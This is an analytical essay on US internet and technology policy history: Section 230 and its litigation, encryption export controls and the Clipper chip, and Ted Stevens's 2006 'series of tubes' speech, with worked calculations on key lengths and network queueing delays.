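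The debate is better evidence, and the Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995) records some of its forecasts. Wyden brought filtering programs to the floor and predicted that the market would give parents the tools they needed. Cox expected engineers to find a way to charge for each use of the network to prevent overcrowding, and he worried that the FCC would slow this down. Most households ended up paying a flat monthly fee instead. Neither man mentioned software that selects posts to hold a user's attention, or advertising based on personal data.

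Section 230 survived these gaps because it depended on the fact that a service receives far more messages than it can check for libel, rather than on the forecasts. That fact became truer as the internet grew. Software can now scan every post, but scanning doesn't reveal whether an accusation against a stockbroker is true. Exon's ban, by contrast, depended on age checks that most online speakers in 1996 could not perform.

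One clause of the amendment might have aged badly. According to the Congressional Record, it would have denied the FCC any authority over "content or any other regulation of the Internet". Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, supported the amendment but had reservations about this clause, because telephone and cable networks might one day merge with the internet. The House and Senate negotiators left the clause out.

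### *Zeran v. America Online*

Kenneth Zeran ran a business from his home in Seattle. On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, and told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number. Zeran had nothing to do with it, and AOL promised to remove the post. But more appeared, and by the end of the month he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. Then a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read one of the posts on air, and Zeran received many death threats.

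Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly. Section 230 says that a service is not a "publisher", but it does not mention distributors. His lawyers argued that AOL was still liable as a distributor, because distributors are liable for libels they know about and Zeran had rung AOL repeatedly.

A federal appeals court rejected this. Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the word "publisher" in the statute covers distributors too. He also thought that liability after a warning would defeat the law's purpose. A service would have to investigate every complaint, and since it could be sued for leaving a message up but not for taking one down, it would delete almost anything that drew a complaint. Services would also have a reason not to look for bad posts, because finding one would count as knowing about it.

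This widened the law considerably. Cox had complained that Prodigy was worse off than CompuServe, and Congress could have fixed that by giving Prodigy the same protection as a bookshop. After *Zeran*, both companies had more protection than any bookshop. A 1998 article, FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, called the opinion "more sweeping, less carefully thought-out" than the trial court's, and objected that the judges had found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision that Congress wrote to encourage screening.

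The critics have the stronger argument about the law's purpose. Cox presented it as protection for "computer Good Samaritans", but it now also protected a service that did nothing after a warning. Wilkinson, however, was right about how people use complaints. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, told the Senate in 2026 that platforms receive huge numbers of false allegations under laws that require removal after notice, and have strong incentives to comply. Either rule leaves somebody without a remedy. Under Wilkinson's rule it was Zeran, who could not sue the person who wrote the posts because nobody had identified that person.

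### Restraint as a policy

Section 230 also declared it national policy to keep the internet's market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The Clinton administration turned that attitude into a programme on 1 July 1997, when it published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Ira Magaziner, a White House adviser, led the work. The Framework set out five principles. Private companies should lead, and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Any necessary rules should be predictable, minimal and simple. Officials should not assume that laws written for telephones and television would suit the internet, and they should support online trade worldwide.

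Despite its restraint, the Framework still called for some rules. It supported strong copyright protection and enforceable electronic contracts, which online businesses needed. On privacy, it favored letting companies regulate themselves, but said the government would reconsider if they failed.

Cox and Wyden were also the main sponsors of the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in October 1998. For three years it stopped states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access, such as a levy on the monthly bill. It also stopped them from taxing online sales but not equivalent offline sales, and stopped two states from taxing the same purchase. States that already taxed access could continue. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, and the last of the older access taxes ended in 2020.

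This act did not exempt online purchases from ordinary sales tax, though many people believe it did. A 1992 Supreme Court decision had prevented states from making a seller collect the tax unless the seller had a physical presence in the state, and the Court overruled that decision in 2018.

The moratorium began as a temporary measure, so it could have worked as an experiment. Its expiry dates forced Congress to vote again but did not make it learn from the results. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared broadband adoption in places with and without access taxes and found that the taxes had at most a weak effect. Congress still extended the moratorium the following year.

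The restraint was also selective. The spending bill with the moratorium also contained the Child Online Protection Act and a separate law limiting the information websites could collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

### Did restraint build the American internet industry?

Cox, who defends Section 230, credits it with making possible countless businesses based on users' contributions. He points out that without it, review sites could face a lawsuit over every angry comment about a restaurant.

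The best evidence for this concerns the cost of lawsuits. Keller gave the Senate the example of Veoh, a video site similar to YouTube that was sued on similar grounds and won, but went bankrupt in the process. A large company can afford a long lawsuit more easily. However, Veoh's case was about copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. In 1998 Congress had given hosts weaker protection against copyright claims, on condition that they remove infringing material after notice, and YouTube became very large under that rule. Veoh's bankruptcy supports Keller's point that lawsuits can destroy small firms, but YouTube's success suggests that an industry can flourish with less protection than *Zeran* provides.

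Comparisons with Europe are hard to interpret as well. Since 2000, European law has protected hosts only until they learn of illegal material, and Europe has produced fewer large platforms. But American firms also had more venture capital, a huge market with one main language, and a computer industry that already led the world, and they came to dominate the European market while operating under European rules. Researchers can't compare American states with and without Section 230 either, because it took effect in all of them on the same day.

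Sites that host reviews and comments at scale probably needed some protection from liability. The bigger claim, that Section 230 or the policy of restraint produced American dominance, is unproven.

### Did it cause the harms?

The critics' complaint about privacy is about the Framework and Congress, because nothing in Section 230 prevents a privacy law. Cox cites a case in which a federal appeals court refused to protect a website that sold people's telephone records. There was evidence against self-regulation as early as 2000, when the Federal Trade Commission surveyed commercial websites and found that only about a fifth of those collecting personal information at least partly followed all four of its basic privacy standards. The commission asked Congress for legislation, but a new chairman abandoned the request the next year.

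The government had promised to reconsider if companies failed, but it took no action when an agency reported that they were failing. The European Union had adopted a general data protection law in 1995, so it was not too early to legislate. It is less clear whether such a law would have restrained American social media companies, since they collected data on Europeans under the European one.

Platforms would often escape liability for harmful content even without Section 230. In 2023 relatives of terrorism victims argued before the Supreme Court that Google and Twitter had aided the Islamic State by hosting its videos. As Wyden and Cox point out, the companies won because the claims themselves failed, not because of Section 230. The First Amendment also protects much of what people dislike on social media, including most hateful speech and misinformation, so a court could not punish a platform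 for carrying it even if Congress repealed Section 230.

Backpage, a classified advertising site, is a much stronger example for the critics. Women who said they had been trafficked through its advertisements sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed their claims under Section 230. Cox says that Backpage had edited advertisements to disguise prostitution and coached its customers, so it was plainly a part-author and had no right to protection. He blames the lawyers for not alleging this and the judges for reading the law too broadly. New plaintiffs who did allege it overcame the same defence in 2018. Even if Cox reads the statute correctly, twenty years after its enactment people with very serious injuries could still lose because their lawyers had framed the case badly. Congress amended Section 230 in 2018 to allow more claims over sex trafficking and had not amended it again by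 March 2026.

Plaintiffs now often sue over a platform's design instead of its content. In 2026 a Los Angeles court reached a verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's reply that she was addicted to other people's posts, not to the platforms. The distinction is hard to draw, because an endless feed is compelling only if it has content. But a company chooses how the feed works, and the law's drafters did not discuss that choice in 1995.

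### Repeal, sunset and slow erosion

In December 2025 senators led by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. The delay is meant to force technology companies to negotiate a replacement. But when the Senate Commerce Committee marked the law's anniversary in March 2026, members of both parties largely rejected repeal or a sunset (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, had once called for full repeal but now feared that without the law platforms would censor more to avoid lawsuits.

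Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat at the hearing, called it "preposterous" to treat the law as untouchable, and noted that Congress reauthorises the Federal Aviation Administration every five years although flying has changed far less than the internet. He is right that a thirty-year-old statute deserves review. Reform is difficult because some reformers want platforms to remove more content and others want them to remove less. Wyden and Cox observed in 2023 that the rival proposals "would all but cancel each other out".

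The interests around the law have also changed. Cox says that no company or lobbyist contacted him in 1995, but that Congress should expect the opposite if it reopens the law, because millions of websites now have a stake in it. This is the entrenchment that Collingridge described, except that people have arranged their affairs around a legal rule as well as a technology.

Congress has had more success working around Section 230. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent once the victim notifies them. For this one category, lawmakers have adopted a version of the duty Zeran wanted. In the summer of 2026, a Senate committee also advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots used by children, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, although the House had already passed a rival package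 that several senators called "toothless".

Judges have meanwhile narrowed the protection. In *California v. Meta*, decided in August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it protection under Section 230. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services of every size will find it harder to end such lawsuits early. If the law is only a defence against liability, a small site may have to pay for a trial before it can win an appeal. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the courts have gradually weakened the law over several years. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron who defends Section 230, had already told a symposium covered by SiliconANGLE (2026) that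 she could not say "with a straight face" that the law's guarantee still existed.

### Does it cover a chatbot?

Wyden and Cox think Section 230 does not cover chatbots, because programs such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content". Miers disagrees. She argues that a chatbot responds to a user's request with material derived from other people's writing, much as a search engine produces a snippet or completes a query. Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* endorses her argument and criticises a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would exclude generative AI from the law. Experts at an anniversary event covered by Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30 AI emerges as new fault line* (2026) also warned that excluding generative AI could dramatically reshape online speech.

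Miers has a good case when a program merely quotes or links to a page, but a much weaker one when the program composes a new accusation. Techdirt's *Liability* describes a 2026 ruling in Munich over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams by mixing up facts about other companies, and had made connections that none of the cited sources contained. The German court treated the summaries as Google's own content. It was not applying American law, but it is hard to name anyone other than Google who "provided" an accusation that no source contained. American courts have also held, in a case about a website for finding flatmates, that a site can help to develop content through wholly automated features.

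The authors' opinion does not bind a court. Excluding chatbots from the law's protection would not make their owners liable for every mistake, because a plaintiff would still have to prove libel, negligence or some other wrong. MacKenzie reports in *On Section 230 Anniversary, Coalition Warns Against AI Law Preemption* that more than two dozen groups opposed a federal halt to state AI laws, telling the Senate it would create another legal shield for large technology companies.

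## Did technical expertise prevent mistakes over encryption?

While Congress was improvising laws on indecency and libel, the executive branch was making encryption policy with some of the world's best cryptographers. They worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. The government also acted early. It already licensed exports of encryption as if they were weapons, and in 1993 it proposed a standard for encrypted telephone calls, when few people had ever made one.

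The government understood encryption and acted promptly, but its policy still failed, which suggests that bad technology law does not come mainly from ignorance and delay. The government gave up the telephone scheme within about five years. In 1995, outsiders cracked the encryption that its 1992 export rule allowed.

### Why the length of a key matters

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a secret number, the key. In ordinary encryption, anyone with the same key can unscramble the message. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares this kind of encryption to a combination lock on a safe. If the lock is well made, a burglar can open it only by trying one combination after another. Computers store a key as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number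 of possible keys.

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who tries them in turn will find the right one, on average, about halfway through. For a 56-bit key the number of possibilities grows by a factor of

2^56 ÷ 2^40 = 2^16 = 65,536.

A computer does little more work to encrypt with a 128-bit key than with a 40-bit key. The only real effect of limiting key length is therefore to make messages easier for other people to read.

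Banks and other businesses mostly used 56-bit keys, the length set by the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in the 1970s for its own unclassified data. IBM's earlier design had a 128-bit key. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, IBM reportedly shortened the key after discussions with the NSA, and critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break.

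### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip called Clipper, which manufacturers could build into devices that attach to a telephone. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* attributes the project to the NSA. As the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) explained, it would work like this:

1. Each device has its own key, in two parts.
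2. Two separate bodies each hold one part "in escrow", so that neither can decode anything alone.
3. Investigators who want to listen to a suspect first get legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order.
4. If the suspect's calls turn out to be scrambled, they show that authority to both bodies, collect the two parts and decode the calls.

Nobody had to use Clipper. To get a market started, the Attorney General would buy several thousand devices with money the Justice Department had confiscated from criminals. The chip used 80-bit keys, so an attacker without the escrowed key parts faced about 17 million times as many possible keys as with DES.

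The FBI had a serious argument for the scheme. American judges can authorise the police to tap a suspect's telephone, but the court order is useless if the telephone scrambles calls in a way the police cannot decode. A classified FBI report of 1992 warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". Clipper would have preserved the police's ability to wiretap without adding to their legal powers, while giving ordinary callers better protection against eavesdroppers than most of them had. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had ordered, expressed doubts about Clipper but accepted that encryption would significantly impair some prosecutions.

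EFF (1993) complained on the day of the announcement that the administration had decided a central question before holding the inquiry it had just promised. There were also more fundamental objections. The government kept the chip's algorithm secret, so cryptographers could not test it freely, although officials offered to let a few invited experts inspect it. Many people did not trust the government with their keys, or doubted that it could protect the keys from thieves and spies. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone whose keys were held by the US government.

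Criminals could also buy other encryption products. Officials admitted this, but hoped that most would use whatever was convenient. The FBI's report had proposed closing the gap by banning encryption that the police could not decode. The White House described Clipper as voluntary, but declined to rule out such a ban when it announced the chip.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, demonstrated a weakness in the system, but the government continued with key escrow for about three more years. In 1996 it agreed to let private companies hold the keys and began to call the idea "key recovery". Officials presented it as insurance for people who lost their keys. This made sense for stored files, but, as the National Research Council had pointed out, hardly anyone needs to recover the key to a telephone call.

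For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from government, industry and campaign groups about why the policy ended. Most thought the technology industry had a large influence. It argued that foreigners would not buy American products with escrowed keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". But Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought court rulings and public anger over privacy mattered most.

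Eleven recollections after a quarter of a century are weak evidence, particularly as one came from Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security and lobbied against the policy. But they are consistent with the timing, as support for escrow collapsed in late 1997, after the European Commission rejected it and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. It is less clear whether industry was right about its customers. Stewart Baker, who was the NSA's top lawyer when the government announced Clipper, says that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim. The agency's expertise in assessing ciphers gave it no special knowledge of what a German bank would buy.

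### The 40-bit limit

No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but exporting it required a licence because it was on the State Department's list of munitions. The NSA advised on licences and, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), routinely refused them until a congressman introduced a bill to free all commercially available encryption from these controls. In July 1992 the NSA agreed a compromise with the Software Publishers Association that let companies easily export mass-market software using either of two approved ciphers, with a key of no more than 40 bits.

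Critics immediately said that the 40-bit key length was too short. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* quoted one who said it would "promulgate a false sense of security". The National Research Council later looked for an analysis that justified the figure, found none, and concluded that 40 bits was most likely a political compromise.

The agreement let software companies meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser rules. The State Department had also published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without a public consultation. These rules were unusually easy to update, but the limit for ordinary software was still 40 bits in 1996 because the people who could raise it did not want to.

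The controls also weakened security at home. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a program, so they sold Americans the weak one too. The controls also left some American firms unable to protect their operations abroad. Intruders copied papers and computer files at one multinational's support office in China. Export rules had hampered the use of encryption there because the site had a Chinese owner.

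The details of the rules could be absurd. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a disk containing the source code from Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The book, which printed the same code, had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas, but the State Department classed the disk as a defence article. Karn sued, and a judge in Washington dismissed the case as a "political question".

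### How quickly the numbers aged

By a common rule of thumb, the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. A factor of 65,536 is sixteen doublings, which would take 24 years. On this reasoning, if people could break 40-bit keys in 1995, they could break 56-bit keys for the same price in about 2019.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
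| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer at MIT | 8 days |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Thousands of volunteers' computers, linked by the internet | 96 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine, improved, with volunteers' computers | 22 hours |

The first public breaks came two years apart. EFF built the 1998 machine to rebut officials who claimed that multimillion-dollar computers would need months to read one DES message, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998). With a little luck, EFF found the key after the machine had tried about a quarter of the possibilities. The search would have taken four and a half days on average.

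The calculation was correct, but it assumed that attackers would spend the same money on the same kind of computer. The volunteers used many computers, and EFF used chips that only tested DES keys. The MIT computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, or 10 for each dollar it cost. According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, EFF's machine tested 92 billion a second, or roughly 370,000 for each dollar.

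That is a roughly 37,000-fold improvement in two and a half years, whereas the rule of thumb predicts about a threefold one. Part of the difference comes from the ciphers, because each 40-bit key took longer to test. Blaze and colleagues thought such effects accounted for at most about eight bits, or a factor of 256. Dividing by that factor still leaves an improvement of more than 140-fold.

Cryptographers had predicted this. In January 1996 Blaze and colleagues estimated that a company with $300,000 could find a DES key in 19 days with off-the-shelf programmable chips, or in three hours with custom ones. EFF's result fell between the two. Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) observed that predictions since the late 1970s about the falling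 cost of a DES-cracking machine had been "dead-on", and that the surprise was how long the government had kept denying that one was possible.

### The National Research Council's advice

The Council's committee had sixteen members, thirteen of them with clearance to see secret material. They concluded that the secrets were not essential to the argument, and that Congress could debate encryption in public. Their main recommendations were:

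- No law should prohibit any form of encryption within the United States.
- The government should relax export controls gradually, starting with easy export of 56-bit DES, and raise the limit periodically as technology improved.
- Approved companies should be able to buy stronger products if they agreed to decode messages when the police had legal authority.
- The government should try key escrow on its own communications before promoting it to everyone else.
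- Congress should consider extra penalties for using encryption to commit a federal crime, and the government should help the police develop new technical skills.

They also wanted mobile telephones to encrypt calls between the handset and the ground station. The call would then travel unencrypted over the landlines, where the police could still tap it with a court order. This would have protected callers from casual eavesdroppers without anyone having to store keys.

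The committee's one conspicuous mistake was to judge that DES was "likely to be good enough for the next decade" because only very well-funded organisations could break it. A civil liberties group broke it two years later. The committee did know that DES would need a successor fairly soon, but chose it because twenty years of public testing had found no serious flaw, and no replacement had such a record. Its advice to keep raising the limit would have corrected the mistake.

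### How the controls ended

The government took up the 56-bit recommendation in October 1996, but only for companies that promised to build key recovery into later products. These companies could export 56-bit products for two years, and they had to show progress every six months to keep their licences. After the two years, the limit for products without key recovery would return to 40 bits.

In September 1998, two months after EFF had shown that 56 bits was too short, the administration dropped the condition and allowed exports of 56-bit encryption to nearly every country. A year later it announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and the rules of January 2000 put this into effect. Some controls remained, including the ban on sales to seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism.

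The administration made these changes itself, but under pressure. Industry had lobbied for years, bills in Congress would have gone further, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing system unconstitutionally restricted the publication of source code. The correction took eight years from the 1992 agreement. That was far longer than the courts took to strike down Exon's ban, but much less than the thirty-eight years it took to correct the Delaney Clause.

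### A dispute about aims

Whether the 40-bit limit was a mistake depends on its purpose. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected to eventually lose much of their ability to read foreign messages and wanted to delay that loss. The council's committee thought the controls had helped. A survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but few foreign companies built encryption into the general-purpose software that most people used. The limit kept encryption weak enough for attackers to break, which helped intelligence agencies read foreign messages but made it harder for companies to keep their plans from competitors.

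Better technical knowledge was not enough to decide between them. Experts could estimate how much a given key would cost to break, or how easily a criminal could avoid Clipper, and the Council's report made the trade-off much clearer. But somebody still had to decide how much commercial security to give up for better intelligence, and for most of the decade the NSA had both the most expertise and a strong interest in the answer. The disagreement continued after the rules ended. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described NSA efforts to put hidden weaknesses into commercial encryption, while Baker still maintains that the agency was right about criminals and terrorists.

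The number itself failed for a more ordinary reason. Any rule with a technical figure in it, including the compute thresholds in recent AI laws, depends on a guess about what people will be able to do with a given amount of equipment. The encryption forecast assumed that computers would improve steadily and arrived at 24 years, but people who changed their equipment needed only two. Twice-yearly meetings did not help, because the NSA could hear the evidence and still leave the figure unchanged.

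## What did Ted Stevens say in 2006, and how much of it was wrong?

Ted Stevens, a Republican senator since 1968, became famous for apparently not understanding the internet at all, whereas the officials who limited exported encryption to 40-bit keys had understood the technology very well. Stevens gave his "series of tubes" speech on 28 June 2006, and two weeks later he was being mocked on national television.

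"Series of tubes," the phrase people remember, was one of the more accurate parts of the speech. Stevens was badly wrong about an email that reached him four days late, and in his remark about a "two-tiered" internet, which drew far less mockery.

### The markup

On 22 June, the Senate Commerce Committee began its markup of S. 2686, a telecommunications bill that Stevens had written. The committee's public notice, *Full Committee Markup* (2006), scheduled another session for 28 June. That day, members debated a net neutrality amendment by Olympia Snowe, a Republican from Maine, and Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota. Net neutrality is the principle that an ISP should not block, slow or favour traffic according to its source, destination or owner. IT World Canada's *Stevens, Stewart, song and dance over 'Net of tubes'* explains that the amendment would have stopped companies such as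 AT&T and Comcast from charging internet businesses extra based on the type of content they sent. The amendment failed on an 11–11 tie.

Stevens had dealt with net neutrality before the speech. In February, he and Daniel Inouye, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had called a hearing on it. The committee's *Net Neutrality* (2006) lists witnesses from the cable and telephone industries and from the internet telephone company Vonage. Stevens missed another hearing in May. John McCain, who chaired it that day, explained in the committee's *S. 2686, Communications, Consumer's Choice, and Broadband Deployment Act of 2006* (2006) that Stevens was meeting fellow veterans of the Flying Tigers, a Second World War flying unit. eWEEK's *Senate Committee Chairman Says No to Net Neutrality* reports that, a week before the speech, Stevens said he wanted no net neutrality rule in the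 bill until somebody could give him a definition of the term.

### What he said

Public Knowledge's *Senator Stevens Speaks on Net Neutrality* offered a recording of the speech the same evening. The recording lasts ten minutes and 36 seconds, but most people encountered the speech as a few written sentences, and the written versions differ. Chardish's *How The Internet Works*, on the discussion site Slashdot, quotes Stevens as saying that the internet is "not a truck", and wrongly dates the speech to Thursday instead of Wednesday. InternetNews' *Tubing With Ted* also has "a truck". The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Telecom Overseer Not Plugged In to Web* and IT World Canada print "a big truck", but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

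Stevens is hard to follow on the recording, partly because he sounds angry. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought that some coherent argument might lie behind the muddle, and tried to restate it in *Taking Stevens Seriously*, which he posted on the blog Freedom to Tinker on 17 July. In outline, his version goes like this:

1. Netflix delivers films by post. When it starts to deliver them by download, the internet will become congested.
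2. Congestion is already a problem. Stevens's staff emailed him on a Friday morning, and the message arrived on Tuesday.
3. The internet is like a series of pipes. If companies push too much through, the pipes fill up and other people's traffic has to wait.
4. The Department of Defense had to build its own network so that congestion would not block its urgent traffic.
5. ISPs should therefore be free to manage traffic, and companies that send enormous amounts should perhaps pay for the extra capacity. The amendment would prevent this.
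6. The internet works reasonably well without regulation, so Congress should wait and see whether a real problem develops.

Felten recognised that Stevens was making two standard arguments against net neutrality rules: that ISPs should be able to charge those who send a lot of data, and that there should be no new rules without an existing problem. He found "nothing scandalous" in these arguments, though he thought Stevens's examples were weak.

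His version makes Stevens sound much better than the recording does. Stevens said his staff had sent him "an internet", and he asked what ten films streaming across the network would do to "your own personal internet".

### How traffic crosses the network

Computers split everything they send into packets, which usually hold at most 1,500 bytes, or about 1,500 letters of plain text. The packets travel between machines called routers over links, which can be cables, optical fibres or radio connections. A router reads the address on each packet and sends it along the next link. It can put only one packet at a time onto a link, so when several arrive together for the same link, all but one wait in its memory.

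*Delay Models in Data Networks*, a textbook chapter, divides the delay at each link into four parts: the time the router takes to process the packet, the time the packet waits in the queue, the time the router takes to put the packet's bits onto the link, and the time the signal takes to reach the other end. Heavy traffic mainly lengthens the wait in the queue.

Stevens said that a message "gets in line" behind other people's material, which is a fair description of a queue, except that the queue holds packets rather than whole films. If a one-gigabyte film had to cross a link of 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second in one piece, an email behind it would wait about 13 minutes. Because both are split into packets that take turns on the link, the email can get through while most of the film is still to come.

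### Could congestion delay an email by four days?

A simple model shows how long a packet waits at a busy link. It assumes that packets arrive at random, that their lengths vary randomly around an average, and that the router has unlimited memory. The *load* is the rate at which packets arrive divided by the rate at which the link can send them. Training notes for ns-3, a program that simulates networks, give the average number of packets at the link as

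load ÷ (1 − load).

Dividing this number by the arrival rate gives the average time that a packet spends there, a result that mathematicians call Little's law. The answer simplifies to

average time = sending time ÷ (1 − load).

A 1,500-byte packet contains 12,000 bits, so a link of 10 megabits per second sends it in 12,000 ÷ 10,000,000 seconds, or 1.2 milliseconds (ms). The formula then gives these averages:

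| Load | Packets at the link | Time at the link |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.4 ms |
| 90% | 9 | 12 ms |
| 99% | 99 | 120 ms |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1.2 seconds |

The delay stays small until the link is nearly full and then rises very steeply, so Stevens was right that a full tube holds things up. But an average delay of four days would be 288 million times as long as it takes to send one packet. To cause that delay, the load would have to be within about 3.5 parts in a billion of the link's capacity, with some 288 million packets at the link. Those packets would take up 432 gigabytes, and routers usually had room for a few seconds of traffic at most.

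On a more realistic bad day, the email might cross fifteen links, all 99 percent full in both directions, and the mail servers might need ten round trips to transfer it. The queues would then delay it by about 36 seconds.

The formula stops working once packets arrive faster than the link can send them. Lecture slides from York University give the average delay in that case as infinite, which is correct for a router with unlimited memory and an overload that never ends. Even in such a router, traffic 10 percent above the link's capacity would add only six minutes to the wait each hour, so a four-day wait would take forty days to build up.

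Real routers discard packets when their memory is full. The sending computer detects the missing packets, resends them and slows down. Real traffic also comes in bursts, which makes queues longer than the formula predicts at the same load. *Delay Models in Data Networks* warns that such models sometimes cannot give accurate figures but often give adequate approximations. An approximation is enough here because Stevens's explanation is wrong by a factor of thousands.

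### Servers that keep trying

Mail servers are a much better explanation. A sender's program hands an email to a server, which stores it and tries to pass it on to the recipient's server. Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2001) set out the technical standard for this exchange in 2006. If a server can't deliver a message immediately, it has to keep the message and try again later. Klensin recommended two attempts in the first hour and then one every two or three hours, and said that a server generally shouldn't give up for at least four or five days. He noted that these failures are typically temporary and happen because the other machine or its connection has crashed.

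If a server broke down on Friday morning and somebody repaired it on Tuesday, that would cause exactly the delay Stevens described, even with normal traffic. Felten thought the cause must have been either a Senate server that was down or "an inattentive person". If Stevens and his staff both used Senate accounts, the message may never have crossed the public internet.

Congestion could in principle have caused the delay indirectly, by making every attempt to connect fail, but this is unlikely. On Klensin's schedule, the server would have tried thirty to fifty times over four days, including a weekend, when office traffic is presumably light. Congestion bad enough to block all those attempts would have cut off nearly everyone else on the same connection, and people would have noticed.

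Stevens's staff could probably have found out where the email was delayed in a few minutes. The standard requires each server to add a line recording when the message arrived, and Klensin pointed out that these lines help people find slow servers. If anyone in the office checked, they don't seem to have published the answer.

The delay itself is quite believable. In *Internet email performance study*, Beverly and Afergan (2005) surveyed mail servers by sending messages to random addresses and using the automatic replies to measure delays and losses. Some delays lasted several days, and one lasted thirty. Some servers answered every message for weeks, then answered only a quarter to three quarters of them for a few hours. Servers belonging to the same organisation often began and stopped losing messages at the same time, and Beverly and Afergan were fairly certain that the cause was the mail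 software or how local administrators ran it.

Email also vanished surprisingly often. *Addressing Email Loss with SureMail* (Agarwal, Joseph and Padmanabhan, 2006), published the month before Stevens spoke, measured email loss over three months. Between 0.71 and 0.91 percent of messages, or roughly one in every 110 to 140, disappeared without either the sender or the recipient being told. Stevens had probably noticed a real weakness of email and blamed the wrong part of the system.

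Email was also a very poor example for Stevens's case, because nobody notices when a message takes an extra tenth of a second at a few busy links. The same delay makes a telephone conversation awkward, so internet calls would have illustrated the danger of congestion much better. The head of Vonage, an internet telephone company, had testified at Stevens's own hearing in February.

### Tubes and trucks

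Engineers commonly call a link a "pipe", as one of Stevens's aides pointed out to the Los Angeles Times, and a bigger link a fatter pipe. Felten asked whether the gap between "tubes" and "pipes" was really so large. It isn't. Both words suggest a channel with a fixed capacity that many people share, which was the point Stevens wanted to make. (The truck is respectable too. York University's slides explain delay with a convoy of ten cars passing through toll booths.)

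The journalist Andrew Blum later defended the phrase more literally. He spent almost two years visiting cables, data centres and the buildings where networks meet for his book *Tubes* (2012). In a passage quoted by Porchlight Books, he wrote that the internet "is, in fact, a series of tubes" nearly everywhere. They run under the sea between London and New York and beside hundreds of thousands of miles of road and railway, and most contain glass fibres that carry light. An engineer who reviewed the book for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on networks, thought it gave Stevens's phrase real credibility.

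Blum is right about the hardware, but that supports only Stevens's use of the word "tubes". The way routers queue data supports the point he was trying to make about congestion. Light does not pile up inside a fibre. Congestion happens in the router's memory at the entrance to the link, and it would happen there too if the link were a radio signal with no tube.

Felten assumed that Stevens misspoke when he said "an internet", and that he meant an email. Stevens said his staff sent it at a particular time and he received it later, so it is hard to see what else he could have meant.

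### Films and the Pentagon

Stevens's claim about films was partly right. Felten doubted that Netflix would use much capacity beyond what it and its customers had already paid for. If he bought an expensive connection and used it to download a few gigabytes of films a month, Felten wrote, "the traffic I slow down will mostly be my own".

That is true of the line into his house, but less so further along. ISPs sell more capacity than they could deliver if every customer used it at once, and neighbours often share a link, so one household's films can slow another's traffic in the evening. Stevens was also right that films were coming. Netflix began streaming about seven months later, and video eventually made up most of the traffic to people's homes. The network could carry it because companies kept adding capacity and stored copies of popular films closer to viewers. The two sides were arguing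 about who should pay for the extra capacity, and these facts don't settle that question.

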